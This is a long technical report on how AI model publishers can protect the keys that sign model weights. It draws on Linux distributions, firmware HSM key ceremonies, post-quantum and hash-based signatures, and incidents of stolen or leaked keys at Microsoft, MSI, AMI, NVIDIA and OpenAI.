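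The archive team's description doesn't state where the working key is kept. The 2009 procedure implies that copies were on Debian's servers at the time, and the archive software must have access to any key that signs automatically. A message to Debian's development mailing list (February 2024) asked what medium holds the project's signing keys, who physically controls it and in which country. It also asked about less visible keys. Every Debian developer has a personal key that can authorise an upload, and an SSH key might give access to a system that can sign. A model publisher has the same problem with any account that can submit a release to its signing service.

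| | Red Hat | Fedora | Debian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the release key is | In HSMs, for keys made from 2006 to at least 2009 | Encrypted in software on an isolated server, by Sigul's design | Not stated; on Debian's servers in 2009 |
| Who can use it | Authorised staff, through company logins | Users with a certificate and a passphrase for that key | The archive software, for the automatic key |
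| How long it lasts | More than 15 years for the second release key | Not stated in the design | One automatic key per release |
| Protection against loss | A separate recovery key, the first one on paper | An open question in the design | Ordinary backups in 2009, plus shares, 3 of 5 |

### Red Hat's post-quantum release key

Red Hat created a fourth release key on 8 October 2025. STIG Viewer (2026), a site that reproduces security settings for US defence systems, lists the key's type as ML-DSA-87 combined with Ed448. Ed448 is a conventional elliptic-curve method, and the combination protects users as long as at least one of the two methods remains secure.

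Red Hat began signing RHEL 10.1 packages with the key, starting with a server-management tool, and claimed to be the only major Linux distributor to have done so. It had modernised its signing systems in the same project. The packaging tools can now use post-quantum keys in an HSM through PKCS #11.

Customers could switch gradually. According to Red Hat's *Verifying RPM packages with post-quantum signatures*, each package carries an RSA signature in the old format, another in the new format, and the hybrid signature. Older machines check the signature they support. They gain no protection from the new key until they require its signature, which takes an extra plug-in on RHEL 9.7. A model publisher could make the same transition by placing a second signature file beside the first, once its signing tool supports a post-quantum method.

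### Signing by machine or by hand

Fedora builds far too many packages for people to approve each one carefully. Pagure's *Signing server setup* explains how a script can supply Sigul with a passphrase, and Fedora uses a companion program, robosignatory, to request signatures automatically. The passphrase then no longer shows that a person was present. A signature made this way shows that a package came through Fedora's build system, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone looked at the package.

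An automated key also has to be available at all hours, so an intruder could use it at any time. A publisher that approves each release by hand can lock its key away between releases. It can also easily count its signatures, so an extra one is much easier to spot than it would be among thousands. If the publisher released four models this year and the HSM has signed five times, someone should investigate the fifth signature.

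Red Hat limits the risk by using different keys for different purposes. It has a key for development builds, and since 2020 another for automatically signing certain packages while it builds containers. Customers can look up the container key but should not add it to the keys their machines trust for updates. The finished container should be signed with the release key. Freexian, which offers extended support for old Debian versions, makes a similar distinction. Its *Secure boot signing with Debusine* describes encrypting low-value keys in software and keeping high-value ones in an HSM.

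Model publishers can fall on either side. Suppose a laboratory releases a model in three sizes, each in a base and a chat version, and offers the original weights and seven quantised versions of each. That makes 48 manifests. If three keyholders spent ten minutes on each one, the release would take 24 person-hours, and their attention would probably lapse long before the end. They could instead approve a single list of the 48 digests, after a second computer had recalculated them from the files. If that took an hour, the total would be three person-hours. The signing service could then have the HSM sign those digests and no others.

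Most laboratories make few enough official releases for people to approve them, even with many quantised versions. Checkpoints saved every few hours during training are too numerous for this and are better signed automatically, with a separate key that outside users never trust. A publisher with a large catalogue that changes daily, or a group that quantises hundreds of other people's models, is closer to Fedora and will need to automate most of its work.

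Manual approval is useful only if the approvers have something to compare the request with. In August 2008, a second person at Red Hat could have stopped the fake OpenSSH packages by noticing that no update was due, but someone shown only a file name and a button would probably have approved them.

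## Oxide and hash-based signatures: offline root keys for firmware

Firmware is the software built into a device, including the first code that runs when someone turns it on. After the 2008 intrusion, Fedora could send its users a new public key in an update. A chip maker often can't do this, because the first code is in read-only memory (ROM), and the public key that checks the next code is either in ROM too or in fuses that the factory burns once. In *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* (2024), zeroRISC, a company that works on security chips, points out that a chip designed now might stay in use for 20 years. For all that time, the private key has to stay secret and usable, and the signature method has to stay unbroken.

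Model publishers have an easier task than firmware makers because the program that checks a model's signature is ordinary software, and a user can update it or save a new certificate. Publishers can guard their keys the same way firmware makers do, but some of the firmware makers' reasons for choosing a signature method do not apply to model weights.

### Oxide's program for a small HSM

Oxide Computer builds server racks and writes their firmware. Its design slides cite three inspirations, Google's Titan, Apple's T2 and Microsoft's Cerberus. Each is a root of trust, a chip that checks firmware before the main processor runs it. Oxide (2021) disclosed a flaw in the LPC55S69, a microcontroller with secure-boot code in ROM, that could let an attacker control what the chip runs next. Oxide found the flaw by chance and believes someone would have noticed it much earlier if the ROM's source code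 had been public. An offline release key doesn't protect against this kind of flaw, because the attacker bypasses the signature check instead of forging a signature.

Oxide wrote its public *offline keystore* program for its first key ceremony. The program prepares a YubiHSM 2, a small USB device made by Yubico. It creates a wrap key for encrypting backups and splits the key into shares.

Yubico already had a tool for this. According to Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 SDK Tools And Libraries*, the tool exports the device's other keys under a new wrap key and displays the wrap key on screen as shares, without writing it to disk. Oxide had four objections to the tool. Its secret sharing relied on a software package that was no longer maintained, and it needed another package that Yubico had not published in the usual place. It also created unwanted objects in the HSM that were hard to remove by hand without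 mistakes, and its prompts complicated the ceremony for the operator.

Oxide's replacement does less, so a reviewer has less to read. This helps because homemade ceremony software can introduce its own faults, as eMudhra's transfer script did. Oxide splits only the wrap key, whereas Yubico's tool adds settings specific to the YubiHSM 2 before splitting. Whoever restores the key must therefore get those settings elsewhere, and probably can't use Yubico's tool to restore it. A publisher that follows this design should archive the restoration program and its settings with the shares.

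Yubico has since replaced its tool with *YubiHSM Manager*, which can run from a script and downloads the once-awkward package automatically. A publisher starting now should try it before writing its own program.

### A complete ceremony on the same HSM

Oxide's README covers the backup program but not the rest of the ceremony. CalyxOS (2026), a phone operating system based on Android, has described a full ceremony with the YubiHSM 2. Its team had considered cloud HSMs, large commercial units and other USB devices, and chose the YubiHSM 2 as a simple way to start signing soon, with a route to something better later. The ceremony went roughly as follows:

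1. The team put its scripts and a copy of Tails on a DVD. Tails is an operating system that runs from removable media. The team made the disc image reproducible, so outsiders can rebuild it and get the same hash.
2. Immediately before the ceremony, the team bought a laptop from a randomly chosen shop, along with a flash drive. It kept the laptop offline from the first time it was switched on.
3. In Windows, which came with the laptop, the operator calculated the SHA-256 hash of the whole DVD and read it aloud. Everyone present compared it with the expected value.
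4. The operator created a Tails flash drive from the DVD and started the laptop from it.
5. The team reset two YubiHSM 2 devices to their factory state, one for daily use and one as a backup, and turned on their audit logs.
6. A script created separate login keys for the signing operator, the administrator and the auditor.
7. The script created the wrap key in an HSM, split it into five shares, any three of which can restore it, and imported the key into both devices.
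8. The script encrypted the shares and login keys to public keys chosen in advance.

In step 3, a doctored copy of Windows could display the expected hash for a doctored DVD. Buying the laptop at random makes this unlikely, because an attacker would have to tamper with many shops' stock. The wrap key is also briefly exposed in step 7, because the YubiHSM 2 can't perform secret sharing and the key has to be in the laptop's memory while the software splits it. Encrypting the shares is safer than showing them on the screen, where a camera in the room could record them.

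The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the scripts for a week, a modest expense for a key that may last ten years. Its report, *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), lists three findings. The most serious, rated medium, was that the checks after a factory reset could miss a rogue administrator key. Someone who had planted such a key before the ceremony might have been able to control the HSM afterwards. The other two concerned a password that was slightly too easy to guess and keys with more permissions than they needed.

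The CalyxOS team signs by hand and connects the HSM only when needed. Whoever holds the device can still sign a malicious app, so the team relies on the audit log to detect misuse. The log has little space, and the team configured the HSM to stop working when the log is full, so the team's software saves the entries to a file after each signing command. An automatic check confirms that no entry is missing. The HSM doesn't sign its log, and the entries contain little detail, so the team also has to keep every file it has signed. A model publisher could keep just the manifests, which are a few kilobytes each.

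Much of the work went into Android's signing tools, which needed nine patches. One tool kept opening connections to the HSM without closing them, and eventually the HSM refused new ones. The model-signing tool already supports PKCS #11, so a model publisher avoids most of this work.

An offline root needs this kind of ceremony, but a subordinate key needs much less. Bernat's *Offline PKI using 3 YubiKeys and an ARM single board computer* describes a small system with root keys valid for 20 years and an intermediate key valid for five. He doesn't back up the intermediate key because the root can certify a new one. A model publisher can treat the subordinate key in its online signing service the same way, so that service never needs access to the root's wrap key or shares.

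### Checking a share before anyone needs it

In Shamir's method, a share looks like a random number, and its holder can't tell whether it is correct. A misprint may not be discovered until three keyholders meet to restore the key, perhaps ten years later. Verifiable secret sharing, which Paul Feldman published in 1987, lets each keyholder check their share on the day of the ceremony.

The earlier toy example used the polynomial 9 + 4*x* + 3*x*² and kept remainders after division by 17. The second keyholder's share was 12. To make the shares verifiable, the ceremony software also publishes a check value for each of the three numbers 9, 4 and 3. It raises 8 to the power of each and keeps the remainder after division by 103, which gives 76, 79 and 100.

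The second keyholder then makes two calculations, again keeping remainders after division by 103:

- from the share: 8¹² = 81
- from the check values: 76 × 79² × 100⁴ = 81

The exponents 1, 2 and 4 are the powers of the keyholder's own number, 2. The results agree, so the share lies on the polynomial. If the printer had produced 13 instead of 12, the first calculation would have given 30. In this example, anyone could recover the secret from 76 by trying 17 exponents, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

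The test shows that the shares fit together, but not that they rebuild the key held in the HSM. If the software had split the wrong key, every share would still pass. The publisher also needs to rebuild the key in a spare HSM and make the same test signature it makes after restoring any backup.

### How Google signs Titan and OpenTitan firmware

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* states that the key for Titan's firmware is in an offline HSM under quorum control, but doesn't give the size of the quorum or the type of HSM. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reported on a Google talk that mentioned several keyholders, offline logs and playbooks setting out who can do what and when.

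According to Google, a device called a Scribe signs the identity record of each new Titan chip at the factory, in a room with no people in it. The Scribe keeps its private key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so stealing the device doesn't reveal the key. Each time it starts, the Scribe must fetch an encrypted copy of the key that only it can decrypt. A quorum meets in person to set up that copy when the Scribe enters service. A publisher that signs models automatically could protect its server similarly.

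Titan's firmware also carries a security version number, which Google raises when it fixes a vulnerability. The signature on old, flawed firmware remains valid, but Google can check over its network which version a chip is running. Model publishers have the same problem, since a mirror could offer a genuine but outdated model with a known defect. A version number in the signed manifest would help only if users' software compared it with the latest version number.

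OpenTitan is an open-source design for a similar chip, whose backers include Google. According to OpenTitan's *Signing Guide*, developers prepare the firmware on ordinary computers and calculate its SHA-256 digests. For the most important keys, staff take the digests to a secure facility, sign them in a ceremony, and bring the signatures back to attach to the firmware. For test chips, developers sign with small USB tokens. The key for one production stage is in Google's cloud key service, and developers access it through their OpenTitan accounts.

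OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes an older design in which the public keys were in ROM and could never change. In the later design, described in *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the keys are in memory that the factory writes once, with four slots for elliptic-curve keys and four for hash-based keys. One slot of each type is for test chips, which leaves up to three of each for production. Software can revoke a key but can't reverse that or add a new one. If a release key leaks, the maker can sign with the next key and revoke the leaked one, but the revocation takes effect only on devices that receive the update.

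### Hash-based signatures and one-time keys

It makes sense to look beyond RSA and elliptic curves because a large quantum computer could break both. zeroRISC cites a 2023 survey in which experts estimated a 17–31% chance that a quantum computer could break a common RSA key within a day by 2033. The estimates did not pass 50% until 2038, when a release key created today could well still be in use.

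LMS and XMSS are signature methods that rely only on hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers. They build a long-lived key out of many one-time keys. In LMS with 24-byte hashes, a one-time key works roughly like this:

1. The signer turns the message into 48 digits, each from 0 to 15, and adds three checksum digits.
2. The private key contains a random secret value for each of the 51 digits. Hashing every value 15 times gives the public key.
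3. To sign the digit 6, the signer hashes the secret value for that position six times and publishes the result.
4. The verifier hashes it nine more times and checks that it reaches the public value.

An attacker who sees the value for 6 can hash it to get the value for 7, but can't go back to 5. The checksum prevents forgery by hashing forward because it goes down when the message digits go up, so the attacker would have to run at least one checksum chain backwards.

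This protection fails if the same key signs two different messages. Suppose a digit is 6 in one message and 2 in the other. The attacker can then produce any value from 2 upwards at that position, and has similar freedom at most other positions. The attacker must still make small changes to a malicious file until all its digits fit. By a rough calculation, that takes trillions of attempts, which a few graphics cards can make in hours. Reusing a one-time key can therefore let an attacker forge a release without stealing the private key.

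LMS combines the one-time keys in a tree. Each leaf is the hash of a one-time public key. LMS hashes neighbouring pairs together, level by level, until a single hash remains at the top, and this hash goes into the long-lived public key. A tree of height 20 has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaves and allows that many signatures. Each signature is 1,740 bytes long and contains the leaf's index, the 51 values of the one-time signature, and the 20 hashes that connect the leaf to the top.

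A laboratory that released 100 models a year with 48 manifests each would need 4,800 signatures annually. A tree of height 20 would last about 218 years, and one of height 15 almost seven. Taller trees take longer to create because the HSM has to generate every one-time key first. A tree of height 20 requires about 800 million hashes, which would take more than two hours at 100,000 hashes a second.

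### Why restoring a backup can repeat a key

LMS and XMSS are called stateful because the HSM has to record which leaves it has used. Suppose a publisher makes a wrapped backup on Monday, when the next free leaf is 400, and signs three releases that week with leaves 400, 401 and 402. On Friday the HSM fails, and the publisher restores Monday's backup to a spare. The spare signs the next release with leaf 400 again. Anyone who has downloaded both releases signed with that leaf could use them to attempt a forgery.

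Two HSMs that share one key for reliability would cause the same problem even if neither failed. The publisher could skip 10,000 leaves after each restoration or give each device a separate range. But people would have to remember either rule during an emergency, and the HSM would still produce a valid signature if they forgot.

NIST's Special Publication 800-208 (2020), the US standard for LMS and XMSS, is stricter. The hardware module that generates the private key must also do the signing, must not let the key out, and must record that a leaf is used before it releases the signature. This rules out ordinary backups. Poschmann's January 2025 slides, *Q Safe Secure Boot*, list the ban on backing up LMS keys among the difficulties for firmware makers. For an LMS key, the standard would not allow the wrapped and shared backups that Oxide and CalyxOS designed.

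The standard replaces backups with a second layer of trees. The publisher creates a top tree in one HSM and uses its leaves to sign the public keys of lower trees in other HSMs. Four lower trees of height 15 give the publisher 131,072 signatures, and no one-time key exists in more than one device. If a lower HSM breaks, the other three can still sign. If the top HSM breaks, the existing lower trees keep working, but the publisher can't add more, so it has to create spare trees early.

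An offline root is the easiest place to use a stateful key. A root that certifies one subordinate key a year needs few signatures, so a tree of height 10, with 1,024 leaves, leaves room for mistakes and repeated ceremonies. Witnesses can record the leaf index of each signature. If an outsider later finds a certificate signed with leaf 7 and the ceremony record skips from 6 to 8, the key made a signature that the record omits.

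### What the NSA requires

CNSA 2.0 is the US National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, including military and classified ones. According to PQShield's *Post-Quantum Secure Boot for Processors and FPGAs*, it requires software and firmware signing to use quantum-safe methods by default from 2025 and exclusively by 2030. The list accepts LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA. PQShield benefits from urgency because it sells post-quantum products, but the NSA set the dates.

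NIST has standardised SLH-DSA, a hash-based method that needs no record of used keys, so its exclusion concerns only national security systems. The statement by Poschmann, also from PQShield, that it is not allowed for "US government use" is too broad. A model publisher that sells to a defence department should choose ML-DSA-87 or one of the stateful methods. Other publishers can use the deadline as a rough guide to when their suppliers will be ready.

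### ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for a long-lived key

ML-DSA avoids the state problem because its private key can sign any number of messages in any order. A publisher can back it up, split it into shares or use it in two HSMs at once. Its signatures and public keys are larger:

| Method | Signature | Public key | Must track used keys | Safe from known quantum attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 97 bytes | No | No |
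| LMS, height 20, 24-byte hashes | 1,740 bytes | 48 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 2,592 bytes | No | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | No | Yes |

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, for another open chip design, gives the signature sizes for P-384 and ML-DSA-87, and the ML-DSA-87 signature is 48 times as large. The few extra kilobytes matter on a chip like OpenTitan, which has only 32 KB of ROM and where signatures take up space meant for code. They would add less than one ten-millionth to the download size of the 131 GB Llama model in NVIDIA's catalogue.

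OpenTitan chose SLH-DSA for its first chips. According to zeroRISC, the project accepted large signatures to avoid the extra complexity of stateful signing, which zeroRISC calls a judgement call. The project was also wary of ML-DSA because it relies on newer, lattice-based mathematics. Researchers had broken SIKE, another promising method, after years of study and after it had reached the last stages of NIST's competition. A flaw in ML-DSA would be permanent in a ROM, whereas a model publisher could replace the method in a software update.

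Speed is less of an obstacle than it first appeared. In *Future of PQC on OpenTitan*, zeroRISC reports that a version of SLH-DSA designed for keys that sign less often verifies signatures more than twice as fast as ECDSA on the chip. This speed depends on OpenTitan's hashing hardware. The first OpenTitan chips are now in production, and Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announces that the second generation will support ML-DSA for secure boot.

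Engineers also disagree about whether to combine a new method with an old one, as Red Hat has done. Poschmann notes that France and Germany require such hybrids, and that a hybrid doubles the boot time with ML-DSA. *To Be, or Not to Be Stateful*, a 2022 paper that tested hash-based signatures on OpenTitan, argues that they can be used alone because hash functions are well understood. OpenTitan nevertheless requires a hybrid of ECDSA and SLH-DSA. A model publisher has little reason to leave out the second check, since it adds only a fraction of a second after minutes of hashing.

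### HSMs and model-signing tools in 2026

Few certified HSMs support these methods yet, as Hurst's count of ML-DSA records showed. Poschmann wrote in his January 2025 slides that NIST's testing programme did not cover XMSS, so no HSM could be certified for it. That may have changed since.

He also pointed out that HSMs protected their backups and connections with elliptic-curve cryptography. A thief who copies such a backup today could decrypt it once a quantum computer can break that encryption, and recover an ML-DSA key that was supposed to be safe from quantum attacks. zeroRISC is right that nobody can "harvest" signatures now to decrypt later, since signatures conceal nothing, but a thief can do this with an encrypted backup of the signing key. Shares encrypted to keyholders' elliptic-curve keys have the same weakness. A buyer should ask how the HSM protects its backups as well as which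 signatures it can make.

The model-signing tool lags behind the HSMs, since version 1.1.1 can't use any of these methods with a key that the publisher holds. Sigstore's wider software has become more flexible. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* describes a shared list of permitted algorithms and new Go implementations of LMS and ML-DSA. The design can therefore accommodate such methods, but Trail of Bits still lists only ECDSA, Ed25519 and RSA suites as supported.

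Trail of Bits also explains why the user's settings, not the signed file, should determine which algorithm to accept. Some software for web login tokens used to read the algorithm from the token itself, and attackers set it to "none" to bypass the signature check. A model verifier that accepts either an old or a new signature has a milder form of this flaw, because an attacker with a quantum computer could remove the ML-DSA signature and forge the elliptic-curve one.

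A publisher that needs to sign models now can use a P-384 key with the existing tool and, if its HSM supports ML-DSA, create an ML-DSA root key at the same ceremony. It can then publish both public keys and add a separate ML-DSA signature to each manifest with a general-purpose program such as OpenSSL (version 3.5 or later). For older releases, it can put all their manifests' digests in one list and sign the list once with the ML-DSA key, without hashing the weights again. It has to do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, because afterwards users could not tell which manifests were genuine.

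## Microsoft, MSI and others: signing keys that were stolen or leaked

Several large companies have lost control of their signing keys, and the best-documented case is Microsoft's. In May and June 2023, hackers used a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to break into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a group linked to the Chinese government. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

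The stolen key was for signing login tokens, not releases. When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, the company's identity system issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the user to the email server. The server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. With the private key, Storm-0558 could forge tokens for other users without knowing their passwords.

### Why the key still worked after seven years

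Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It ran separate identity systems for consumers and businesses. The business system replaced its signing keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys only occasionally and by hand. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It intended to automate the process but had not done so by 2023, and no system warned staff that an active key was getting old.

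The key should have worked only for consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun, at customers' request, to publish the public keys for its consumer and business systems in one place, and it had not properly updated its token-checking software to distinguish between them. Business email servers therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which gave the group access to almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

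A model publisher could make both mistakes. If replacing a key has caused an outage before, staff have a good reason to put off the next replacement. If users' software accepts any key on the publisher's list, a key meant for internal checkpoints can sign something that passes as an official release.

### How the key got out

When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and an attacker with a quantum computer.

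Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that Storm-0558 got the key through the account of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the engineer received access to Microsoft's corporate network. The group was inside that network between April and August 2021. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote on its blog that its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved for debugging, had accidentally included the key. It said staff had then moved the dump to a system that the engineer's account could reach.

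Microsoft had never found a dump that contained the key. It realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and admitted this to the investigators in November, but did not correct the post until March 2024. It still suspects that the key left the secure signing environment because of operational errors and that the group reached it through the engineer's account. No log confirms this, and it is still unknown whether the group also took other keys.

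The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. The finding most relevant to a long-lived release key is that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up an alert for old keys.

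If Microsoft's hypothesis is right, an HSM that never exports its keys would have prevented the theft, because the key would not have been in the memory of a program that could crash. An HSM would not have stopped an insider who copied the key before it was loaded into the HSM. An offline root would have added little, because Microsoft's own servers check the tokens and the company could already withdraw a key centrally. It did so within about two weeks of the State Department's warning.

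### How Microsoft protects its token keys now

TechTarget reports that Microsoft has updated both of its identity systems to generate, store and automatically replace their token-signing keys in Azure's managed HSM service. Microsoft announced the move in September 2024, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

Microsoft then began moving the computers that request the signatures to confidential virtual machines, whose memory is encrypted so that someone who controls the underlying server can't easily read it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* reported in April 2025 that the consumer signing service had moved and that the business service was following. A Microsoft executive said the improvements help to close routes that the company suspects Storm-0558 used. By November 2025, about 95% of the business system's signing machines had moved, according to Microsoft's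 *Secure Future Initiative what's new*.

The summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the latest on the same security programme, lists three objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. It mentions a new Azure Integrated HSM but gives no newer figure for the signing machines. The HSMs make it much harder to repeat the 2023 theft. The confidential machines protect the software that is allowed to request signatures, which an attacker who can't copy the key would target next.

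### Forged tokens and forged releases

A forged token has to pass through Microsoft's servers, so it leaves traces. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a more detailed mailbox log and had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". After Microsoft withdrew the key, its identity system no longer used it, so investigators knew that any new token signed with it was forged.

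Users check a model's signature on their own computers, which may be offline, and the publisher never sees the result. If someone stole the signing key, the publisher would probably find out only when a user reported an unfamiliar file. A public list of genuine releases would make such a report more likely.

Microsoft also had trouble warning victims. Some took its messages for spam, and Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password might be fraudulent. A publisher whose release key has been stolen or leaked has to tell users to stop trusting the old key and download a new one, but a scammer could send the same message. If users already have the public half of an offline root key, the publisher can sign the announcement with the root key so that users can verify it.

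### MSI's firmware keys

Firmware keys resemble model release keys more closely because they sign files that stay in use for years. In April 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message attacked the computer maker MSI and later released a 1.5-terabyte archive. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, describe private keys in the archive alongside firmware source code and a production database. Both work at Binarly, which searched its collection of firmware for products that depend on these and other leaked keys:

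| Leak | How the keys got out | Private keys | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, October 2022 | A public GitHub repository, posted by mistake or on purpose | 5 for Boot Guard, 1 for a sensor hub | 47 from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
| MSI, April 2023 | Ransomware attack | 4 for Boot Guard | 116 from MSI |
| | | 27 for firmware images | 57 from MSI |
| | | 1 Intel OEM key | 14 from several makers |
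| Clevo, 2025 | Inside a firmware update package | 2 for Boot Guard | 15 Gigabyte firmware images |

Nobody had to break into Clevo, because its update package contained the private keys, some of them in unencrypted files.

Boot Guard is an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware before running it. The manufacturer permanently burns a hash into the hardware to identify an upper key. That key signs a short manifest naming a lower key, which signs the information used to check the startup code. MSI can't change the hash in a computer it has already sold. Matrosov and Pagani give this as the reason some firmware released in 2025 still depended on leaked keys.

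Boot Guard therefore already has two tiers, like an offline root with a subordinate key. The permanent hash is an obstacle only if the upper key leaks, so at least some of the upper keys probably leaked. Two tiers offer little protection if a thief can copy both keys. If MSI had kept the upper keys offline, it could have certified new lower keys and distributed them in a firmware update. The update would also have had to make computers reject the old manifest, because the thieves could otherwise have kept using it.

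A non-exporting HSM would have kept the private keys out of the archive. The intruders might still have requested signatures, but only until MSI removed them from its network. Anyone with the archive can now sign with the keys, though installing malicious firmware still requires access to the target computer or a user who falls for a fake update.

### PKfail: a test key in finished products

American Megatrends International (AMI) writes basic firmware that computer makers adapt for their products. AMI included a sample Platform Key in this firmware. The Platform Key is the top key for Secure Boot, which checks the signature on an operating system's startup program. Anyone who has the private half of the Platform Key can authorise a second key and use it to add a malicious program to the permitted list. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature*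 (2024) explains that manufacturers are expected to create their own Platform Key in an HSM. Many shipped AMI's sample instead, although its certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK".

Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) traces one private key to a public GitHub repository, where an employee of a firmware contractor apparently posted it. Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) dates the leak to December 2022. The key file was encrypted, but its password had only four characters. Even with 95 possible characters for each position, a computer trying a million passwords a second could test all 81 million or so combinations in less than 90 seconds. The repository stayed public for at least four months, and Binarly says it was the first to report that it contained a Platform Key.

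Binarly found 22 untrusted Platform Keys across almost 850 device models, in firmware released between 2012 and June 2024. It found the private half of only one, which Schneier reports was used on more than 200 models. The other test keys may not be public, but AMI had shared them with its business partners, so no manufacturer could know who had a copy.

The certificate for the leaked key expired in November 2021, but manufacturers were still releasing firmware with it in June 2024. The firmware didn't act on the expiry date or the warning in the name. According to the CERT Coordination Center, the firmware only compares keys with a list stored on the device. Lenovo had already published a notice about AMI test keys in 2016.

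A Platform Key can be changed with a firmware update, unlike a hash burned into hardware. Microsoft and its partners have released a tool for replacing test keys. When Matrosov and Pagani repeated the scan, they found no affected devices among those released so far in 2025. Older affected computers remain vulnerable until their owners install a fix, if one exists. Intel told the CERT Coordination Center that it no longer supported its affected products.

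To prevent this, each manufacturer needed its own key in its own HSM, and a final check that the test key was gone. An HSM at AMI would not have helped, because AMI made the test keys to share with manufacturers. An offline root would not have helped either while the firmware trusted a test key directly.

A model publisher could repeat the mistake by testing its signing process with a key stored in an ordinary file, then leaving that key's certificate in the public verification instructions. Before launch, the publisher should sign a dummy model with the test key and confirm that the verification command in the instructions rejects it.

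In the same scans, Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2024 and only six in Acer's. A smaller set of keys is easier to protect, but each loss affects more devices. A model publisher with an offline root can create a separate subordinate key for each model family with little extra work, since users still need to save only the root certificate. Losing one subordinate key would then cast doubt on one family instead of the whole catalogue.

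### NVIDIA's expired certificates

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it exempts some older certificates to keep old hardware working. Criminals soon used the keys to sign malware in NVIDIA's name.

NVIDIA does not appear to have disclosed where it kept the keys, and no reliable public count of victims exists. Administrators could set Windows to block the drivers, but NVIDIA couldn't make every computer do so. A non-exporting HSM would have stopped the thieves from copying the keys, provided no earlier copy existed elsewhere. An offline root would not have solved the main problem, because a higher authority had already certified both keys for a limited time and Windows didn't enforce the limit.

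Model signatures have a similar weakness. If a publisher uses one release key for ten years and a thief steals it at a random moment, the key has an average of five years left before it expires. Using a new subordinate key each year cuts that average to six months. But the thief can still sign a model after the key expires and backdate the signature by changing the clock on their own computer. Rejecting every signature from an expired key would also reject genuine older models, so users would need trusted timestamps to show when each model was signed. Bundles made with a held key lack these timestamps.

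The publisher can at least destroy each private key, including all backups, when its signing period ends, because users need only the public key to check old releases. If NVIDIA had done this when its certificates expired, the thieves would have found no keys to use.

### OpenAI's certificates: exposure without proven theft

OpenAI replaced the certificate for its Mac apps, such as ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, twice in the spring of 2026. The certificates did not cover model weights, but the incidents involved the signing process of a large AI laboratory.

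The first incident began on 31 March, when someone published malicious versions of Axios, a popular programming library. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026), the attackers had hijacked a maintainer's account, and Google linked them to North Korea. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated GitHub job used in signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version. The job had access to the signing certificate and the credentials for notarization, Apple's check of software distributed outside its app store.

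OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, based on when the malicious code ran and when the job received the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The job had used a movable version label instead of a fixed one, and it had no minimum waiting period for new packages. A delay of a few days might have given others time to discover the malicious version first.

The second incident, announced on 13 May, was more serious. Malware from another compromised library, TanStack, infected two employees' devices and stole "limited credential material" from some internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products. OpenAI describes the signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted" but does not say outright that the attackers took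 them. It had been introducing stronger protections since the Axios incident, but neither device had them yet.

OpenAI found no misuse of its certificates in either case, so neither exposure was a confirmed theft. It still had to re-sign its apps, and Mac users had to update theirs twice. Each time, OpenAI gave users about a month before revoking the old certificate, because revocation could stop older versions from opening.

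The delay was reasonable because Apple stopped notarizing software signed with the old certificate, so a Mac would block a newly signed fake unless the user overrode the warning. Apple also issued OpenAI's certificates, so users could accept the replacement without changing what they trusted, which is the main benefit of an offline root. A publisher that signs model weights with its own key has no equivalent of Apple and must provide the root and the list of genuine releases itself.

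An HSM that does not export private keys would have removed the risk of their leaking from a job or a repository. But the malicious code in the Axios case ran inside the signing process, so it might still have been able to request a signature from the HSM. OpenAI could then have searched the HSM's log for unexpected requests, instead of inferring from the job's timing whether someone had copied the keys.

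### What a thief could do with a model release key

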